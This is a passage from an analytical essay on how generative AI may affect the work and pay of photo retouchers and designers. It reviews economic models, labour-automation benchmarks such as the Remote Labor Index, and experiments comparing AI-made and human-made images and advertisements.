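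Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labour income can rise under partial automation, and that exposure scores, which average over tasks, overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another in this way. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans interprets this to mean that the remaining tenth may be a bottleneck that limits the quality of the whole service, so it gains value as the rest gets cheaper. But the remaining tenth may also just be a smaller job that fewer people do.

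I doubt the argument carries far in catalogue work.

Once the colour in a picture matches the product, more time spent on it adds little, and a web shop won't pay for the extra work. Whether editors can fill the hours they save then depends on demand for more images. The argument that saved time goes into improving the work fits advertising better, where a client who finds a picture "too sweet" can keep asking for skilled changes.

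Imas adds that the number of tasks in a job matters. A firm that automates one task out of twenty still has to pay someone for the other nineteen, but automating the last one saves a whole wage, so firms will invest more to fully automate a job with few tasks. By this reasoning, an assembly-line editor at Pixelz who knows three to eight of the roughly 35 steps is easier to replace than a freelancer who takes the photograph, retouches it and deals with the client. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model firms that let AI do several neighbouring steps in a chain, and show that work need not go to whoever has the comparative advantage in it. A colour correction between two automated steps might go to the software even if an editor does it better, because passing the file to her and back costs money.

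### Which part of the job the machine takes

Pay and employment can move in opposite directions. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two American occupations that computers changed. Accounting clerks lost mostly simple tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept the problem-solving. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so pay rose and employment fell. Inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks, such as checking records against rules, and kept the counting and stocking. More people could do that work, so employment rose and pay fell.

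| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Typical real hourly pay, 1980 | Typical real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations, since a pattern in two could be a coincidence. They compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks had disappeared and which were new, and rated how expert each task was by how rare and specialised its vocabulary is. Relative to the rest of the economy, occupations that lost expert tasks tended to have falling pay and rising employment, while those that lost simple tasks tended to have rising pay and falling employment. Autor and Thompson assume an elasticity above 1, and they acknowledge another plausible explanation for what happened to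 accounting clerks, that firms needed only so much bookkeeping.

The same masking software could affect two retouchers in opposite ways. In bulk catalogue work, much of an editor's training goes into drawing clean masks. Once software draws them, the editor only has to spot errors such as a leftover hanger, which a newcomer can learn to do in days. More people can then compete for the work, and buyers may start choosing among them by price (commoditization). For a retoucher in advertising, the main skill is interpreting what the client wants, and drawing masks is a chore. Automating it leaves her with harder and probably better-paid work, but some colleagues who were only good at masks won't qualify for that work.

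### A market without a middle

Pessimists point out that much image work only has to be adequate. If software can make an adequate picture of a coat for a shop, an editor who offers a slightly better one has little to sell. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) explains why the price of adequate work should collapse. Copying a finished picture has cost almost nothing for decades, but making a new one took human time, and that scarcity supported middle-class creative work. Once an image generator has been built, each new picture also costs almost nothing.

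Zhang and Zhang (2026) model such a market in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*. Customers differ in how much they care about quality. Better human work costs more, and its quality is limited by the worker's skill. AI work costs a twentieth as much, but they cap its quality at 65% of the human maximum.

To see why the middle of the market disappears, suppose a client will pay 20 cents for each point of quality on a 100-point scale. An editor who reaches 70 points could once charge that client up to $14. Then software offers 65 points for $2. The editor's five extra points are worth $1, so the client will now pay at most $3. An editor who reaches 100 can still charge $9. If half an hour of either editor's time costs $5, only the better one can stay in business as a human retoucher. The other can use AI or leave. Zhang and Zhang's market therefore splits into people who quit, people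 who sell AI work and people who sell expensive human work, and nobody sells work only slightly better than the AI's.

In Zhang and Zhang's baseline, the share of potential customers who buy anything rises from 14.4% to 48.2%. AI ends up serving 35.4%, while the human share falls from 14.4% to 12.8% and the human price from 2.32 to 2.00. Human revenue therefore falls by about 23%, even though the market has more than three times as many customers. Zhang and Zhang also account for the extra clutter buyers have to search through as AI work piles up. If buyers mind this enough, cheaper AI leaves everyone worse off on balance.

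They then simulate 50 human creators adapting over 200 periods. The number still active drops almost to zero between periods 40 and 60, then recovers to about 18% of the original, mostly people who moved from technical to creative skills. Zhang and Zhang searched for settings under which some creators, but not all, survive, so the 18% isn't a forecast. The move to creative skills also largely follows from their assumption that AI learns those about five times more slowly than technical ones. The gap in the middle is a more robust result because it requires only a cheap technology with a quality ceiling. But the gap moves up as the ceiling rises, so editors who are above it one year may not be the next.

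*Dream machine* (2026) argues that customers pay extra for human-made work mainly when it comes from top creators, such as name-brand designers, or from those who serve a small local or cultural niche. Mid-career professionals who make competent, ordinary work get little of this premium. This is one author's reading of recent data, not a measurement. A closer parallel is self-published fiction on Amazon, where *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of books making sales grew faster than revenue did.

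### New buyers and new work

Optimists can argue that cheap pictures could create work for human editors. In Zhang and Zhang's model, most new customers are people whom the old prices had kept out. In image editing, that could be a corner shop that never hired a retoucher. If even a tenth of these customers later want something the software can't do, human editors may gain clients they would otherwise never have had. The model leaves this out because each customer picks only one option.

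Displaced workers may also find jobs in occupations that don't exist yet. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites an estimate by Autor and colleagues that about 60% of Americans working in 2018, and 74% of professionals, had a job title that nobody held in 1940. This is strong evidence that new work arrives, but the same data suggest that it arrives slowly. Titles added during the 1980s made up 3.8% of labour in 1990, and titles added during the 1990s made up 11.4% in 2000, 23 years after the first mass-market personal computers. The same interval after DALL-E 2's public release in 2022 ends in 2045, when many of today's retouchers will have retired. The timing is far from settled, because another count, by the economist Jeffrey Lin, shows new work falling from 8.2% of employment in 1990 to 4.4% in 2000. Neither count shows whether the people who lost the old jobs got the new ones.

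Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work, including new tasks, given enough computing power. In his model, as computing expands, the economy automates every bottleneck, and wages converge on the cost of the computing that could do the same work. If software could check an image as well as an editor for two cents, an editor could charge only two cents. The bottleneck argument therefore holds only while the job includes something the software cannot do.

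### Prices, quantities, hours and people

These accounts make different predictions, and four kinds of record would distinguish them.

| Account | Price per image | Images bought | Paid human hours | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients already have enough images | Falls | Rise a little | Fall | Fewer of the same editors |
| Cheaper images bring in new buyers, and people check them | Falls | Rise faster than the price falls | Rise | More editors |
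| The remaining tasks are a bottleneck | Holds up for demanding work | Any change | Steady, with more time on the hard parts | The same editors, at higher hourly pay |
| Software takes the expert part | Falls | Rise | Steady or rising | Newcomers, at lower hourly pay |
| The middle hollows out | Splits into very low and high | Rise a lot, nearly all AI-made | Fall | A few top editors |

A rise in the number of images is consistent with almost every row, so it does little by itself to distinguish between them. Prices and quantities together are more informative because they give the elasticity, but a researcher also has to know whether a person worked on the extra images. Data on hours are the hardest to get. Gans (2026) shows in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* that two jobs with identical payroll records can differ in hours and task mix, for example because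 people put extra effort into the parts they enjoy. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, he asks for records of how long workers spend on each task before and after they adopt AI, measures of the quality of what they still do by hand, and job advertisements that would reveal new specialist roles.

Records also need to follow individuals. A marketplace with 1,000 retouchers before and 1,000 after may have kept all of them or replaced every one with a cheaper beginner, and the headcount would be the same in both cases. Pixelz logs its editors' brush strokes, so it could probably work out the minutes of human work per image. Such records mostly don't exist for freelancers who charge by the picture.

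## Tests of AI on real editing and design projects

Researchers can also test AI directly on jobs that clients have already paid people to do. They give an AI system the same brief and ask people to compare the two results. These tests measure capability, while displacement would show up later, in prices and hours worked.

### 240 jobs from the freelance market

The broadest test of this kind is the *Remote Labor Index*, from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) paid 358 freelancers on Upwork an average of $41 each for a sample of past work, and added some work from outside the platform. After several rounds of filtering, they had 240 projects in 23 categories, including graphic design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project had taken a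 professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and a few had taken more than 100 hours.

An AI agent, a system that works through a job on a computer by itself, gets the brief and the client's files and must deliver finished work. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried grading with detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

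In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, automated six projects, a rate of 2.5%. Five other agents had rates between 0.8% and 2.1%. Manus succeeded mostly on low-priced jobs, and its six projects were worth $1,720 out of nearly $144,000 for the whole set.

The judges agreed with one another 94% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because it mostly reflects how bad the work was. Two judges who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time ($0.975^2 + 0.025^2 \approx 0.95$), because they would both reject nearly every project. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work improves.

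About 46% of the deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% included corrupted files. A deliverable could have more than one fault. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the brief asked for eight minutes. Others drew childlike pictures out of basic geometric shapes, or showed a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next.

The few projects on which some agent matched or beat the professional were mostly creative work, especially audio and images, and included advertisements and logos. Frey and Osborne's 2013 forecast had treated creative work as one of the kinds of work safest from automation, but it was one of the first that AI agents did well enough to sell.

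### From six projects to 99

The scores then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from mid-2026, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The Decoder and other outlets had first reported 16.1% for Fable 5. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects. The final 15.8% corresponds to 38 of 240 projects, so Fable 5 seems to have passed about three of the remaining 22.

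*The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports, from Anthropic's launch figures, that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% by November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8%. Fable 5.2 therefore passed 99 of the 240 projects, while the best agent about a year earlier had passed six. With so few projects, chance could move a score like 41.3% by about six points either way. The half-point gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra could therefore be due to chance, but the lead both have over Manus is too large for that.

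Some of the improvement came from better working conditions. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs (including GIMP for editing pictures and Inkscape for drawing), and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent acted as the client, opening the files and sending the work back until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. A studio could provide the same conditions, so the improvement is real, but the 2.5% figure probably understated what the models of 2025 could do.

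The index is hard for outsiders to check. The team keeps 230 of the projects private so that developers can't train on them, and the *Remote Labor Index* page in the benchmark catalogue of Epoch AI, a research group, is labelled "Not enough info".

For designers, a bigger problem is that the headline rate mixes 23 kinds of work. If a fifth of the projects were graphic design, an overall rate of 41.3% could mean a pass rate of 70% in design and 34% elsewhere, or 10% in design and 49% elsewhere. The early successes with logos and advertisements point towards the higher design rate, as does the Center for AI Safety's remark that current models finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. But the center's showcase projects were harder, and Fable 5 failed all three. The model's redesigned engagement ring had crude prongs, and its 60-second cartoon advertisement for a tree-care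 company was better than earlier models' but still below a professional's.

### The bathroom that wasn't there

The third showcase project required a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a scanned plan, site photographs and measurements. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model of the room was a malformed, untextured block. An architect's client needs the picture to match a room that a builder can build, so the human judges had good reason to open the 3D file. A furniture shop that only wanted an attractive bathroom as a background for its towels could have used the picture as it was.

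The same deliverable shows a weakness in automated judging. The Center for AI Safety built a software judge that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. It tuned the judge on older models until the overall pass rate matched the 3.3% rate from human judges, then tried it on newer models.

| Model | Pass rate, human judges | Pass rate, software judge |
|---|---|---|
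| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judging software put the models in nearly the right order but overstated their pass rates by a factor of two to three. At most about a third of the GPT-5.5 projects it passed could have satisfied the human judges. The Center for AI Safety attributes the overstatement to the software's limited ability to operate professional programs, a skill the agents also lack. If the software can't inspect a project's geometry, it can judge only by how the image looks.

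The same weakness matters for training, since a model trained on scores from software, as FireRed's partly was, will drift toward whatever the software overrates. A studio that replaced its human checkers with an automated judge would also send clients a lot of work they would reject.

### A designer at a research group

Epoch AI, which studies progress in AI, ran a smaller test on the work of its own staff. It gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, roughly the background a new employee would get, and a single attempt with no human help.

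*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye count this as failure because a manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one design task, the models received many examples of Epoch's house style. Fable 5.1 put so much information into its chart that it was hard to read, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one.

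Image models learn from hundreds of millions of pictures in training, but a client can supply perhaps a few dozen examples of its house style. To match that style, the model has to work out what the examples have in common, including what the designer chose to leave out. Hong and colleagues found that models were generally worse at picking up patterns from examples than at clearly defined tasks such as coding.

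The test also leaves out a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops each task once AI masters it, AI will keep scoring low even as the staff's workload shrinks, so low scores are only weak evidence that their jobs are safe.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six models met the standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 had just passed 41.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. These results can both be right because a freelance client accepts or rejects a piece of work as a whole and can forgive a weak detail, while a score of 100% from Epoch requires meeting every criterion. If a job has 20 criteria and a model meets each one 95% of the time, independently, it meets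 all of them only 36% of the time ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$).

Epoch's tests are also very small, and making charts for researchers is an unusual kind of graphic design. The tests show that in late 2026 the best models still couldn't replace this one designer, whose employer knows exactly what it wants and has the expertise to notice when it doesn't get it.

### What professional designers preferred

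For *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) recruited 28 designers, video editors and other creative workers from Contra, a network for independent professionals. These workers made about 15,000 judgments of AI-made advertising images, brand images, product videos, web pages and desktop apps. The benchmark compares AI models with one another, so it can't show whether AI matches a human designer. Its value is in the reasons the professionals gave for their choices.

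The benchmark covers three stages of a project. In ideation the designer looks for a direction, in mockup she develops it, and in refinement she asks for specific changes to a nearly finished piece. For each prompt, professionals compared the outputs of four unnamed models two at a time, picked a favourite from each pair, and rated every output from 1 to 5.

Hopkins and colleagues conclude that no model led at all three stages in any type of work, but by one of their measures, the share of first places, Google's Gemini 3 image model did lead throughout for brand images. For advertising images, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 led in the early stages and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 led in refinement. Someone still has to choose the right model for each stage, although software could probably learn to choose among so few.

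The criteria for a good image also changed as the work progressed. Typography came up in 3% of comments on advertising images during ideation and about 34% during refinement. Agreement between the professionals, on a scale where 0 is none and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.35 to 0.55. Designers can agree on whether a headline is readable, but when every version was technically sound, they relied on taste. One brand designer said "all four images could be used as brand visuals" and chose the ones that felt most alive.

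The reviewers' tastes also differed sharply. One found an image from the Flux 2 Pro model "editorial and stylish", while another thought it looked cheap. A reward model that averages such opinions would give its highest scores to images that neither reviewer loves. A human designer has the advantage of needing to please only her client, whose tastes she can learn.

AI designs may already show the effects of averaged taste. *AI Models Beat Humans on the Design Brief* (2026), an AI-written article in Pipeline Mag, describes an October 2026 test in which 15 models designed app screens. Every model met over 90% of the criteria in the brief, and the best did better than the human reference. But the models' designs resembled one another more than they resembled human work, and they varied less from brief to brief. Tests that compare one AI design with one human design can't detect this, and neither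 can a client who buys a single logo, until a competitor uses a very similar one. The sameness hardly matters for catalogue pictures, which are supposed to look alike, but it could become a reason to keep paying people for branding.

### What people on Reddit ask for

Editing an existing photograph is a narrower job than any of these. *REALEDIT*, which supplied training data from Reddit, also sets aside 9,300 requests as a test. They were posted between 2012 and 2021 on two forums, one for general Photoshop requests and one for restoring old photographs. Two annotators checked each example by hand.

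The requests are more ordinary than those in artificial test sets. People seldom ask to add an object, since the photographer usually included what they wanted. More often they want strangers, shadows or parked cars removed, or bad lighting and blur fixed. People are the main subject in about 55% of the pictures, based on a sample of 500. Earlier training sets had a very different mix of edits, and "adding a rainbow" made up a significant share of one of them.

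*REALEDIT* trained a model on its Reddit data and compared it with six older ones. Crowd workers picked one edit from each pair they were shown. The new model's rating was 165 points above the next best, which means people would prefer its edit to that model's about 72% of the time. Even so, a software judge gave it only 4.6 out of 10 for carrying out the request, against 2.4 for the runner-up. All these models are from earlier generations of the technology, so their scores are out of date, but the list of what people want is probably still current.

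The team found that returning the original picture unedited earned the highest score on four of five standard measures of similarity. Removing a cigarette butt from a photograph of a beach changes very few pixels, so the untouched photograph is almost identical to the correct answer. A developer who relied on those measures would reward models for leaving pictures unedited.

Crowd workers also don't know the people in the photographs, a limitation the team acknowledges. If software slightly changes the shape of a grandmother's mouth while removing a crease, a stranger can think the portrait is well restored even though it no longer looks like her to her family. The team therefore posted its model's edits in reply to new requests on Reddit. Some owners were pleased, and one marked a red-eye correction as solved. These few replies don't show what share of requests the software could satisfy,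 which is what a retoucher would most like to know.

### Faces, lettering and working files

Editing models fail on faces because most of them regenerate the whole picture in compressed form, including the parts nobody asked to change. At the sixteenfold reduction that the Qwen team uses, a face 64 pixels wide in a group photograph is only four positions wide. The program that turns the compressed version back into pixels then has to rebuild the likeness. *REALEDIT* reports that the standard program reproduced faces poorly and that replacing it helped considerably. That evidence comes from old software, so a model from late 2026 may fail less often.

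The Human Creativity Benchmark provides more recent evidence of the related failure, changing things the client didn't ask to change. Many requests for a small correction to a product video resulted in new elements in the scene. Google's Veo 3.1 began with the highest rating for following the prompt, 3.84, and ended with the lowest, 2.78, when the task was to make precise corrections. These were video models from around the start of 2026, and still images are easier to keep consistent. But this is still a problem for anyone hoping to use a generator for retouching, since most of a retoucher's job is to leave the rest of the picture unchanged.

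AI models' trouble with exact lettering seems to be going away. By the refinement stage, professionals were marking some models down for their typography but praising Seedream 4.5 for its own. Clients have a reason to switch to a model that has largely solved the problem, so other models' mistakes protect typesetters only briefly.

Working files are harder to judge. A designer normally hands over a layered file, which keeps the product, background and text separate so that a colleague can later change the price without rebuilding the advertisement. Most image generators produce one flat picture. Mazeika and colleagues found that missing source files were among the common reasons for incomplete work in 2025, and GPT-5.5's bathroom picture had the same kind of defect a few months later. Agents that operate GIMP or Inkscape can save layers, so they could in principle deliver proper files. However,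 the Remote Labor Index leaves out some of the most relevant projects because they use proprietary formats that its judges couldn't easily open.

### What a test without a client leaves out

The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, so it does not test how AI handles clients who change their minds. The freelancers who had done the projects supplied the briefs afterwards, and Mazeika and colleagues wanted the briefs to contain everything necessary to complete the work. That is sensible for a test, but it means that somebody had already turned any vague complaints from the client into usable instructions. *REALEDIT* goes further. In one case, a language model reduced a poster's story about a photograph taken at her grandmother's wake to an instruction to restore damage and improve clarity.

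The tests also don't measure who is responsible for mistakes. If a retouched advertisement shows a pocket that the coat doesn't have, the shop can make a freelancer redo the work and may refuse to pay. With software, the shop bears the loss unless it pays someone to check the work. This matters most for large brands and hardly at all for a person selling an old bicycle.

Both omissions make AI look closer to replacing people than it is, while the comparison with a professional's work makes it look further away. Freelancers chose which projects to sell to the researchers, and presumably few offered their worst. A client who would have paid $200 for good work may also be content with mediocre work for $2, which the test would count as a failure.

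AI also doesn't need to succeed very often to be worth trying. Suppose a job costs $H$ if a person does it, one AI attempt costs $c$ (including the client's time to check it), and the attempt succeeds with probability $p$. Trying AI first and hiring a person if it fails costs $c + (1-p)H$ on average, which is less than $H$ whenever $c < pH$. If $p$ is one of the index's best scores and $H$ is the cost of its median job, then $pH$ is the most a client should pay for an AI attempt at that job.

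| Date | Best automation rate | Projects passed | Most worth paying for one AI attempt at a $200 job |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 | $5 |
| Mid-2026 | 15.8% | 38 | $32 |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 | $83 |

Fable 5 was by far the best agent in mid-2026, but at its full budget of $150 it would not have been worth trying on a $200 job. Picture editing is much cheaper to attempt. One attempt at a retouch might cost about 27 cents, made up of ten cents of computing and half a minute of checking at $20 an hour. If the same retouch costs $10 by hand, AI is worth trying first if it succeeds more than 2.7% of the time. A client who made three independent attempts, each with a one-in-three chance of success, would get at least one good result 70% of the time, though the real figure is probably lower because a model that distorts a face once is likely to do it again.

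This calculation assumes that the client can recognise a good result. A shop owner can see whether the hanger is gone, but she may not notice that the coat's white has shifted slightly, or know that the file won't print properly. When only a trained person can spot the fault, the price of an attempt has to include paying someone to check it, and a freelancer who checks and repairs AI output may be selling much the same skill as before.

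## Experiments with people who make or buy images

The Remote Labor Index measures AI agents that work alone. Design work is more often done by a person who uses AI for parts of it, and a customer then decides whether to buy or click on the result. Researchers can study both the work and the customer's choice by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI, or to see different pictures, and comparing the groups.

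Much of what economists expect from such trials comes from studies of text work. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) cites a trial by Noy and Zhang in which AI cut the time for mid-level professional writing by 40% and raised its quality by 18%, and a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which an AI assistant made customer support workers 15% more productive. Less skilled workers gained most in both. This makes sense if the assistant mainly supplies good practices that experts already know. If the same holds for image work, a beginner with AI could come close to an experienced retoucher, and the retoucher's experience would be worth less.

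### Making advertisements with a partner

Ju and Aral recruited 2,234 Americans through an online panel, most of them presumably not designers, and had them make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The researchers randomly paired each person with another participant or an AI agent. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and could chat, write copy and choose pictures much as a person could. Every team had 40 minutes, seven stock photographs and access to the image generator DALL-E 3. Another 1,168 people then rated the ads on seven-point scales.

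People with an AI partner submitted 50% more ads per person than people with a human partner. Raters scored the AI-partnered teams' text 0.32 points higher and their images 0.14 points lower. Both kinds of team could use the same image generator, so the experiment didn't compare machine-made pictures with human ones, and the lower image score probably reflects poorer choices of picture. Ju and Aral suggest that GPT-4o was bad at judging which picture would appeal, while two people could argue until they found one they both liked.

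The 50% gain is in output per person. If a pair of people made 20 ads, or 10 each, a person working with AI made 15, so the pair still produced more in total. The experiment also had no one working alone. Someone who spent no time chatting with a partner might have made 15 ads too, in which case the AI contributed nothing.

Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where users saw them 4.9 million times. They could detect no difference between the two kinds of team in click rate or in cost per click. A full point of image quality went with a cost per click about 18 cents lower, on an average of $7.53, and even that link was shaky. If it's real, the AI teams' weaker images cost the advertiser about two cents a click. Few clients would hire a second person to save that. (GPT-4o and DALL-E 3 are also old by now, and newer models may well choose pictures better.)

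### Designers and the managers who brief them

*Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of Figma Make, a tool that changes a design in response to typed requests. The researchers work for Figma, the design software company that makes the tool. They recruited 50 product designers, who design apps and websites, and 50 product managers, who decide what an app should do and often leave the design to someone else. Half of each group could use the tool and half edited by hand. Everyone had to alter screens from a social media app until they matched a picture of the finished result, and a moderator stopped the clock when they did.

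| Task | Designers' average change in time with AI | Managers' average change in time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a light screen dark | 1 min 21 s slower (could be chance) | 3 min 13 s faster (could be chance) |
| Add an option to a menu | 1 min 10 s faster (could be chance) | 4 min 34 s faster |
| Build a pop-up comment panel | 7 min 41 s faster | 15 min faster |

Across all three tasks, AI saved managers nearly 23 minutes, or 35%. Stewart and colleagues estimate that it saved designers 7.5 minutes (17%) in one statistical model and only 3 minutes in another, where the saving could be zero. In the second model, managers took 26.5 minutes longer than designers when neither group used AI, and about 7.5 minutes longer when both did.

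These times cover only people who finished. The tool raised the share of managers who built the comment panel by 38 percentage points, roughly from three in eight to three in four. The times with the tool therefore include weaker managers who would not have finished without it, so managers' true gain in speed may be larger than the table suggests. However, Figma sells the tool, and the trial gave everyone an exact picture of what to make, when working that out is a large part of a designer's job.

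I think the managers' result matters more for designers' employment than the designers' own. A designer who saves seven minutes on a comment panel still builds the panel, but if the manager can now build it herself, the designer loses that task.

### Does AI narrow the gap when the work is visual?

Figma's trial fits the pattern from writing and support work, and so does part of the evidence on other design work. In the laboratory experiment in *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process*, AI made designers at every level more creative while they were looking for ideas. When they carried out an idea, less expert designers still improved, but experts gained no creativity and worked less efficiently, apparently because the AI's way of working clashed with their own. A field experiment with professional designers supported this explanation. In practice, the gap between experts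 and less expert designers would narrow somewhat less, since experts can switch off a tool that slows them down.

Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues (2025), in *Expertise Elevates AI Usage*, compared 50 professional artists, active for 22 years on average, with 49 laypeople of similar education. All of them wrote prompts of up to 30 words for the same image generator, first to copy a picture and then, in a creative task, to make an image as different from it as possible. Software scored how closely each result resembled the original. The artists did better at both tasks, but being an artist explained only about 3% of the variation in scores for copying and 1% for the creative task.

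Give both groups a pencil and the difference would be obvious at a glance. Eisenmann and colleagues didn't run that comparison, so their experiment can't measure how much the generator narrowed the gap, though it's hard to believe that the answer is "not much". Nor does skill at prompting look like a safe refuge for artists. GPT-4o, writing prompts under nearly the same rules, copied about as well as the artists did and got further from the originals in the creative task. (Distance from an original is a thin measure of creativity, and no client asks for it.)

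People who make pictures without a generator still have an advantage in originality. In *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human and AI gap* (2025), 255 people judged the creativity of a set of pictures. They rated visual artists' pictures highest, followed by those of non-artists. Pictures by AI working from human ideas came close behind, and those by AI with little guidance came last. So the evidence for a narrower gap is stronger for carrying out a design that somebody has already specified than for deciding what the picture should be.

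The gap can also narrow because skilled people produce worse work. *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which AI sped up professional illustrators' early gains in quality but made further effort much less rewarding. Many of them chose to save time and accept a worse final picture. Suppose an illustrator working by hand would score 50 after one hour, 70 after two, 85 after three and 95 after four, but with AI would score 75 after one hour and 80 after two. If she stops when another hour would add fewer than eight points, she'll work at least four hours by hand and reach 95, but with AI she'll stop after one hour at 75.

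This doesn't fit well with Gans and Goldfarb's bottleneck argument that workers put the hours they save into the remaining tasks. Workers may do so only when extra effort still visibly improves the picture and a client will notice.

### The missing trial of retouching

None of these experiments timed retouchers on photographs. The closest is Figma's dark-mode task, which, like turning a white coat navy, calls for one change to a finished picture. AI saved the designers no time on it. But a Figma file keeps every button and line of text as a separate object, so a designer can recolour them quickly without AI. A retoucher with a flat photograph has to find the edges of the coat first, so AI may save her far more time. Pixelz's figures on masks suggest this too, but they come from the company's own operations and have no comparison group.

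A proper trial wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could give the same hundred photographs to retouchers with and without an editing model, and measure the time until a client who doesn't know whether the model was used accepts each picture. That time would have to include repairs to faces and other details that the model changed without instruction.

### What viewers prefer

Hartmann, Exner and Domdey (2025), in *The power of generative marketing*, began with 2,400 human-made marketing images. Software described each one in words, and seven image generators made new versions from the descriptions. Ten people rated each image. Four of the seven generators scored higher than the originals on quality, but the best, Adobe's Firefly 2, led by only 0.16 points on a seven-point scale. Only one generator beat the originals on realism.

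They also paid three freelancers $100 an image to complete four briefs for the drinks brand Red Bull, and gave the generators the same briefs. Each of 1,575 people rated one image. DALL-E 3 beat the freelancers on five of ten measures, including quality (by 0.65 points) and match to the brief (by 0.56). People who saw its images were no more inclined to buy the drink than people who saw the freelancers' images.

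The test had 1,575 viewers but only four human-made pictures, so it was smaller than it looks. One freelancer delivered a lime-flavoured can when the brief asked for mint, and another supplied an illustration instead of a photorealistic selfie. A real client would have sent both back, but Hartmann and colleagues allowed no revisions on either side. Those two mistakes probably account for some of DALL-E 3's lead.

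Their last test used real advertisements on Meta's platform. A marketing expert picked a stock photograph of two hands holding puzzle pieces, and seven image generators made versions of it. People clicked on the DALL-E 3 version in about 0.80% of views, compared with 0.53% for the photograph. The other six versions ranged from 0.40% to 0.54%, about level with the photograph or below it. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as DALL-E 3's in about one of 500 comparisons, or about one in 70 after allowing for the fact that it was the best of seven, so its advantage is probably real. But all seven generators worked from an idea that a photographer had come up with and an expert had chosen.

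AI did better at making whole ads than at editing human ones in a study by Lee, Todri, Adamopoulos and Ghose. According to NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox*, ads made entirely by AI drew up to 19% more clicks than ads by human experts, while human ads modified by AI did no better than the originals. Dataiads' *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025*, a vendor's blog post, reports 105,999 views in the field test and click rates of 3.73% and 4.44%. According to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*, the modifications included new backgrounds and faces, and viewers found the modified ads less realistic.

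I don't think these results should reassure retouchers. An advertiser who believes them will stop commissioning the photograph rather than ask AI to retouch it, so there will be no retouching to do. A shop selling a particular coat can't do this, because the picture has to show that coat.

The AI advantage seems to shrink as the comparisons get stricter. In an early version of *AI in Disguise*, which covered over 7,000 advertisers and 16 billion ad views, AI images won more clicks only if they didn't look like AI. But advertisers who choose AI images may differ from those who don't, so *AI in Disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) compared "sibling" ads. Siblings come from the same advertiser, on the same day, in the same campaign, according to BestMediaInfo's *AI-generated ads deliver human-level CTR in live campaigns*, which apparently describes the same work. It reports that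 AI and human-made ads had roughly the same click-through rate.

Newer systems may do more than match human-made images. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) describes a system that beat both human-made visuals and another AI model tuned only for looks. But matching human-made images is enough to tempt most advertisers, because a DALL-E 3 image costs four cents, compared with $9 for the stock photograph and $100 for the freelancer.

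### When viewers know

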